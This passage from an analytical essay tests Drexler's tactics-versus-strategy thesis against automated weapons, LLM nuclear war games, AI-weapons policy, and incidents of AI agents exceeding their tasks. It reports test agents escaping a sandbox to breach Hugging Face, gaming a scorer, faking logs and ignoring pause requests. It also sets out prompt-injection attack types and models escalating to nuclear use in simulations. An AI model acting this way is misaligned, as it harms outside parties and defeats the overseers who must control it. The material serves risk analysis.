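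Defenders against payment fraud, for example, can impose the delay cheaply. Suppose someone posing as a supplier asks a company to send $100,000 to a new bank account. The company can hold every payment to a new account for a day while an employee calls the supplier on a number already on file. Holding the money for a day costs about $14 at 5% annual interest. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent and the call always exposes it, the hold prevents an average loss of $100 per request. The attacker may use AI to write a thousand convincing requests a second, but the money stays in the company's account until the employee has made the call.

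## Armed conflict and who makes the strategic decisions

War is a hard test of Drexler's prediction that competitors will hand tactics to machines and keep strategy for people, because a ship's crew can't delay an incoming missile the way a company can hold a suspicious payment for a day.

### How ships fire without approval

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds. Many warships carry an automatic gun called Phalanx to shoot down such missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, its radar searches for objects whose speed and course threaten the ship. The gun fires at one, tracks both the target and its own rounds to correct its aim, and stops when the threat is gone.

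Aegis, the US Navy's larger combat system, launches missiles at targets much further away. Its crew can approve each launch or write a "doctrine" beforehand that defines what the system may fire at by features such as speed, height and area. In the most automatic setting, Aegis fires at anything that matches the doctrine unless the crew stops it. Officers might use that setting in the open ocean during a war and turn it off near a civilian air route.

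Such a doctrine is a standing policy. People choose the mode, the area and the types of target, and the system chooses when to fire within those limits. It does not plan beyond the engagement. Its main weakness is that it can use only sensor data, so an airliner on an unusual course may match the criteria for an attacker.

Human approval doesn't remove this danger. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The officers made the decision themselves. They believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing.

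### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members, after the system misclassified the aircraft as missiles. The US Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, which matches two out of 11.

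The error rate was so high partly because Iraq fired so few missiles. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriots shot down about one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up only 0.2% of engagements. The Defense Science Board found that the batteries' operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

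The operators would also have struggled to catch a mistake. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very badly, and batteries shared little information with other air-defence systems. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft.

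The Board recommended giving operators more control, along with better identification and better links between systems. The extra control would achieve little without the other two, because an operator who sees only the software's classification has nothing to check it against.

As Drexler expects, people set the policy and the machine handled the tactics, but the policy was wrong for that war. Extra seconds to decide on each launch would have helped less than noticing, over days, how many friendly aircraft were flying.

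### Drones and jamming

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once somebody has activated it. At first, operators steered most small attack drones in Ukraine by video over a radio link. Jammers break that link, often close to the target, where the drone is far from its operator and near the enemy's equipment.

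Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses the link to its operator 500 metres from a truck. The drone needs 20 seconds to cover that distance, and a truck moving at 10 metres a second will travel 200 metres in that time. Software that follows the truck in the camera image can complete the attack without the operator.

If the operator marked the truck before the link failed, a person chose the target and the software only steered. A drone could instead search for its own target after losing contact, perhaps with permission to attack tanks within a two-kilometre square for ten minutes. That would make it an autonomous weapon by the definition above, but its goal would be no more open-ended than Phalanx's.

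Drones can withstand jamming without making decisions onboard. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't block. The operator keeps control until impact, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

There is good evidence that drones in Ukraine can steer themselves to a target an operator has marked. The evidence that they choose their own targets is weaker. In 2023 the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out some attacks without human oversight, but the company had a product to promote. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Kargu-2 drones used in Libya could attack without a data link, but it didn't establish that one had killed anybody in that mode.

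The position was still unclear in late 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* cites Reuters reporting on concerns about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A News cautions that public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

A captured drone might not show whether it operated with human approval, since the same hardware may work with or without it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. An armed force under pressure could therefore remove the approval step from such weapons by changing an order, without developing anything new.

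### When a fast exchange becomes a war

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war", a military version of the Flash Crash. Opposing automated forces could respond to each other so quickly that a minor incident became a war before leaders had discussed it. People would still have the authority to choose the strategy, but the machines' tactical choices would already have determined it.

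Suppose two navies tell their drones to fire back when attacked, and a faulty drone fires first. If each attack provokes an average of 1.5 more and each round takes ten seconds, the tenth round of replies will contain about 58 attacks, less than two minutes after the fault. If each attack provokes an average of only 0.8 more, the exchange will die out after about five attacks.

One navy can prevent runaway escalation even if the other keeps its rule for retaliating. If each attack by one side provokes an average of 1.5 replies and each attack by the other provokes 0.6, the number of attacks shrinks by 10% over each pair of rounds, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. But the restrained navy has to leave some attacks unanswered, which an enemy who starts a war deliberately can exploit. There is also no authority that can halt both navies the way a futures exchange could pause trading for everyone during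 the Flash Crash.

A flash war is plausible, but no known war has started this way. It doesn't require goal-directed agents, since two simple rules for returning fire are enough to start one. A system that considered the consequences might even hold its fire. The scenario is a stronger objection to Drexler's separation of tactics from strategy than to his preference for bounded systems.

A government might also give up control on purpose. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. Schelling's buyer gained in the same way from a board that couldn't meet to raise his limit. Drexler expects leaders to delegate high-level decisions only to a machine they trust to choose as they would wish, but here the threat works because the machine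 would do something its owners might refuse to do when the time came. A fixed rule could provide that commitment, so even this reason for delegating strategy doesn't require an agent.

### Approving what nobody can check

Leaders can also lose control of strategy while still approving every decision. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Anonymous intelligence officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. Because the military disputes the officers' accounts, they are weak evidence of what happened in particular strikes.

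Suppose a targeting tool makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and an officer without independent information rejects two of the wrong ones and approves the other 98, including eight mistakes. The record shows a human decision every time, but whoever set the tool's threshold for suspicion had more influence on the result. A commander who lowers that threshold to produce more targets can change thousands of recommendations at once.

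Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how far people defer to machine advice by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew the least were slightly inclined to distrust it. Overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public in no danger, so officers in combat may behave differently. But the result suggests that a short introduction to a targeting tool could make its users too trusting.

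### War games with language models

In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of strategy for invented nations in simulated wars, while another model determined the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed significant early escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally took violent or nuclear action.

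Payne ran a newer set of 21 games at King's College London, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time and chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

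At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne counted three cases in which a model reached all-out nuclear war, only one of them by choice. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still extreme level, and the simulation's random accidents raised it to the maximum. The opponent couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate attack. The models never chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when losing.

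GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under time pressure. Against other models, it lost all four games without a stated deadline but won six of the eight with one, and in games with a deadline it always reached at least the tactical nuclear level. If the six wins had been spread at random among the 12 games, all six would have fallen in games with a deadline only about 3% of the time. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different crisis scenarios, so the time limit may not be the only cause. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model restrained in slow tests will stay restrained in a fast crisis.

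Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts. In the scenarios about escalation, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and most of these recommendations were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about national survival and nuclear strikes raised the rate for three models.

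The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This weakens one of Drexler's fallbacks for sudden surprises, in which a leader chooses quickly from a menu of excellent options. A leader in a hurry may ask only once, and asking these models again could change the advice.

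None of these games shows what would happen in a real war. Payne's games had fictional states and fixed victory conditions, and each ended with a winner, so a model that conceded ground moved closer to losing. A real government may avoid a disaster for both sides by conceding something. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game by destroying the opponent, who cannot retaliate. The experiment fixes nine rounds of history, asks for one final decision, and varies only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese rather than English.

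Payne also cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Such comparisons give commanders a reason to make strategic decisions themselves, but commanders may not do so if a rival appears to be winning with faster AI advice.

### The rules in late 2026

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the main US directive on autonomous weapons, requires weapons to be designed to let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, notes in a letter to the defence secretary that the directive's procedures also limit where such weapons operate and ensure that people can stop them. These are much the same limits that make a system bounded in Drexler's sense.

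In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A Senate panel has approved a bill that would define human judgment more precisely. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would require that people be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. It would also require records of how the weapon selected targets, which would help investigators tell whether a person had made a real choice.

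The Pentagon has also fought one of its suppliers over who sets the limits on the use of its AI. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not drop its concerns that its Claude models might be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems. A court in California found the Pentagon's actions unlawful under one statute, but on 25 September 2026 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under another.

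Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing in November. The dispute is between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and neither wants Claude to choose military strategy. The Pentagon's insistence on an obedient system fits Drexler's view that leaders guard their authority. But the Pentagon is also resisting outside limits on what it may delegate.

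States have publicly taken a firmer position on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made similar statements. They caution that language models may still influence the assessments and options given to decision-makers.

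There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. A review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention requires consensus.

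Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Jamming gives Ukraine a strong reason to use autonomous drones, so its position suggests that a country at war may accept limits if they also apply to its enemy. It would still need a way to check the enemy's compliance, which is difficult when a change in software or orders can remove human approval.

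### Whether the line holds under pressure

Drexler's prediction has been right so far about who holds formal authority. There is no public evidence that a government has let an AI system choose its war aims or decide when to start a war, although military secrecy would make this hard to detect. As he expected, armed forces delegate decisions most readily when they must be made within seconds.

The line between tactics and strategy is weaker in practice because people can hand over strategy gradually by widening a tactical mandate. Suppose a commander first allows drones to attack tanks in a two-kilometre square for ten minutes. Under pressure from a faster enemy, the commander later allows them to attack any military vehicle in a 50-kilometre square for a week. The second mandate covers 625 times the area for about 1,000 times as long. It still has limits and an end, so it is not an open-ended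 goal, but the drones can now decide where much of the week's fighting takes place. If that fighting determines whether the war spreads to a neighbouring country, the commander has, without deciding to, delegated part of the strategy.

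## What autonomous agents cost the side that uses them

A commander who lets drones choose targets over a wide area is also responsible when they choose the wrong ones. An agent helps its side only if its gains against the opponent outweigh the harm it does to its owner, and few of the agent trials described so far measured both. An agent can exceed its task without instruction, or an opponent can feed it content that makes it act against its owner.

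### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to break into one program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other method would fail. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access.

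The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks kept looking for other ways to pass. One found it could leave notes in a software store that all the agents used, and others replied. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there were from the unsolved 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

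*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an investigation of the agents' messages and reasoning, carried out at OpenAI's offices for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. The attacking agents reached the internet through flaws in the software store, found login details that people had exposed online, and used them to enter Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories.

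Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face thought they were looking for the test's solutions. According to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60% focused mainly on the scorer and 30% on solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough, because Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

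The attack gained the agents nothing. Many had already found their flags through a shortcut but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Each agent had a bounded task and a budget, which Drexler's model allows. They still collected login details and gained control of other people's computers, although Drexler expects that kind of behaviour from goals of indefinite scope. Many runs lasted for days, which probably contributed by giving stolen access time to become useful. Notes also let plans outlast the agents that made them, as Shah's point about external memory would suggest. The agent that started the message board passed its findings to a newer one with the same task and a larger budget, and the newer agent then coordinated hundreds of others.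 Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

### Nine days to find the source

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a bounded service, a language model that sorts security alerts. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, still not knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, after an alert about other activity on its own network, and connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, nine days after they first got in.

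Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some earlier warnings and failed to act on others. An internal team noticed the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents then overloaded the software store, and OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, which closed the route the agents had used to take control of it. By 8 July agents had found another way to reach the internet. Unlike Knight Capital's faulty program, which repeated one mistake until people stopped it, these agents looked for a new route when OpenAI closed the old one.

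Agents that alter their own records make supervision harder. Wijk and colleagues found faked command results in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. All the cases they saw were small tests, and the agents' reasoning mentioned fooling the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the such attempts it observed changed the logs its scorers or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

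OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and, by 25 July, all training and use of the main model involved. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says this pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their six days at OpenAI studying the attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI may also face legal costs. Schneier asks why the authorities haven't charged it under the US computer fraud law.

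### Other tests that went out of bounds

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that malicious software published by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) describes a similar problem at AISI, which had given agents live internet access while they attacked a simulated network. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of the 19 incidents AISI identified, and another company's models were involved in the rest.

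AISI has also measured how often models attack systems outside their task in fully simulated settings. The attacks were supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

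The testers had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards. AISI disabled OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, in both the simulation and the test with live internet access. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI also left out the standing instructions it gives its commercial models, the second model that reviews risky actions, and the system that monitors agents' reasoning. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI cautioned that the versions it tested with live internet access were not commercially available and did not reflect ordinary use.

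The tests are strong evidence that agents can go beyond a bounded task on their own. But a company can't use them to estimate how often this would happen in normal use, because safeguards were missing, the tasks were very hard and, in OpenAI's case, the budgets were unusually large.

However, a company defending its network may have to remove some of the same safeguards. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands when the company tried to analyse the attack, because the models' filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used a model on its own computers instead. A defender could still keep the standing instructions and the review of risky actions.

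### Content that turns an agent against its owner

An opponent can also exploit an agent's authority. Suppose the agent defending the company against the 3 a.m. intruder reads a file in which the intruder has written that the night's transfer is an approved test and that the agent should unlock the account. This message can't mislead a service that only counts gigabytes, because the service never reads it. The agent is more flexible because it reads files that may contain evidence, but reading them also gives the intruder a way to influence it.

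Google DeepMind researchers, in *AI Agent Traps* (2026), classify such attacks by what they target:

- what the agent perceives, for example through text that people can't see
- how it reasons
- what it remembers
- what it does
- how large numbers of agents affect one another
- the person who supervises the agent

Persistence and autonomy both give attackers more to target. Attackers can corrupt the memory an agent keeps between jobs, or exploit its power to take actions such as unlocking an account. A service that keeps nothing between jobs and can only report avoids both risks.

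In the Hugging Face attack, a message influenced an agent in this way, but it came from another agent rather than an outside enemy. The first agent had written in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and paused. The other agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first treated this as authorisation and continued, although nobody with authority over either agent had approved anything.

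An intruder who can keep trying needs a planted instruction to work only once, as with the filter that let through one attack variant in 100. The company could have one service read the files and pass only a category, such as "normal" or "suspicious", to a second service that can lock or unlock accounts. A planted instruction could still produce the wrong category, but it couldn't give the second service new orders. The company would lose any useful detail that didn't fit the categories, just as a negotiator that reads only prices misses a good offer about delivery.

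### When the agent's lead disappears

With invented numbers, we can work out how much harm an agent can do before a pipeline becomes the better choice. Suppose a company faces 100 attacks a year and loses $200,000 each time one succeeds. A pipeline stops 90 attacks, leaving losses of $2 million. An agent stops 95, leaving losses of $1 million. If the agent causes r more incidents a year than the pipeline, each costing C, its lead disappears when

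r × C = 5 × $200,000 = $1 million.

| Cost of one incident | Rate at which the agent's lead disappears |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 a year |
| $1 million | 1 a year |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 years |
| $100 million | 1 in 100 years |

The result depends heavily on how many attacks the agent faces and how much each successful one costs. If hardening cuts attacks from 100 to 20, the agent prevents only one more loss a year than the pipeline, and a $10 million incident every 50 years would offset that benefit. If there were still 100 attacks but each successful one cost $2 million, the agent could cause a $10 million incident every year and still match the pipeline.

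A company would have trouble showing that its agent is safe enough. If the agent gets through 1,000 simulated nights without an incident, the company can be 95% confident only that incidents happen on fewer than about three in 1,000 nights, or roughly one a year. That is good enough if incidents cost well under $1 million each. If they cost $10 million each, the company would need about 11,000 nights without an incident. It could run many simulations at once, but they would have to resemble real attacks, including attempts to turn the agent against the company.

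Limits can be worthwhile even if they make the agent less effective. Suppose the original agent causes a $10 million incident once in ten years, which leaves it with no advantage over the pipeline. Tighter permissions reduce the cost of an incident to $1 million, but the agent now stops only 93 attacks. Each year, it still prevents $600,000 more in losses than the pipeline and causes an average of $100,000 in damage, for a net advantage of $500,000. The limits have to be built into the permissions to work. Agents in the ExploitGym runs knew that Hugging Face was outside their task, and an instruction alone is no more reliable for keeping an agent within its task than for keeping a negotiating agent within its budget.

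### Whether training can cut these costs

Developers may be able to make such incidents much rarer. OpenAI reports that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in commercial products can reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. In the example, a 100-fold cut would turn one incident a year into one a century. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But these are OpenAI's own results, and it improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

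OpenAI says in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Astra completed more attacks than Sol in AISI's simulation, but completing an attack depends on skill as well as inclination. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, Sol would have succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them. A more skilled model can therefore do more damage without being more inclined to break the rules. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also reports scope violations in independent tests, so the evidence that training is solving the problem is mixed.

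### Rivals who don't care about the harm

A rival might use a dangerous agent because other people would suffer most of the damage. If the rival in the example paid for only a tenth of the damage, it would benefit until its agent's incidents did $10 million of damage a year, instead of $1 million. This strengthens Gwern's argument that a few adopters can pressure others to follow.

OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents deliberately and calls this a credible near-term threat. The Hugging Face attack was an accident, so it isn't an example of deliberate use. The known case of deliberate use, GTG-1002, is some evidence against the forecast, since its operators kept the main decisions for themselves.

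Even an attacker who doesn't care about harm needs agents that do what he wants. The agents in the Hugging Face attack got in one another's way, sometimes ignored requests to pause, and spent days on a plan that couldn't improve their scores. An attacker whose agents behaved like that might get caught before they stole anything he could sell. A defender has even more reason to be careful, because its agent works inside its own network and the defender would bear most of the damage.
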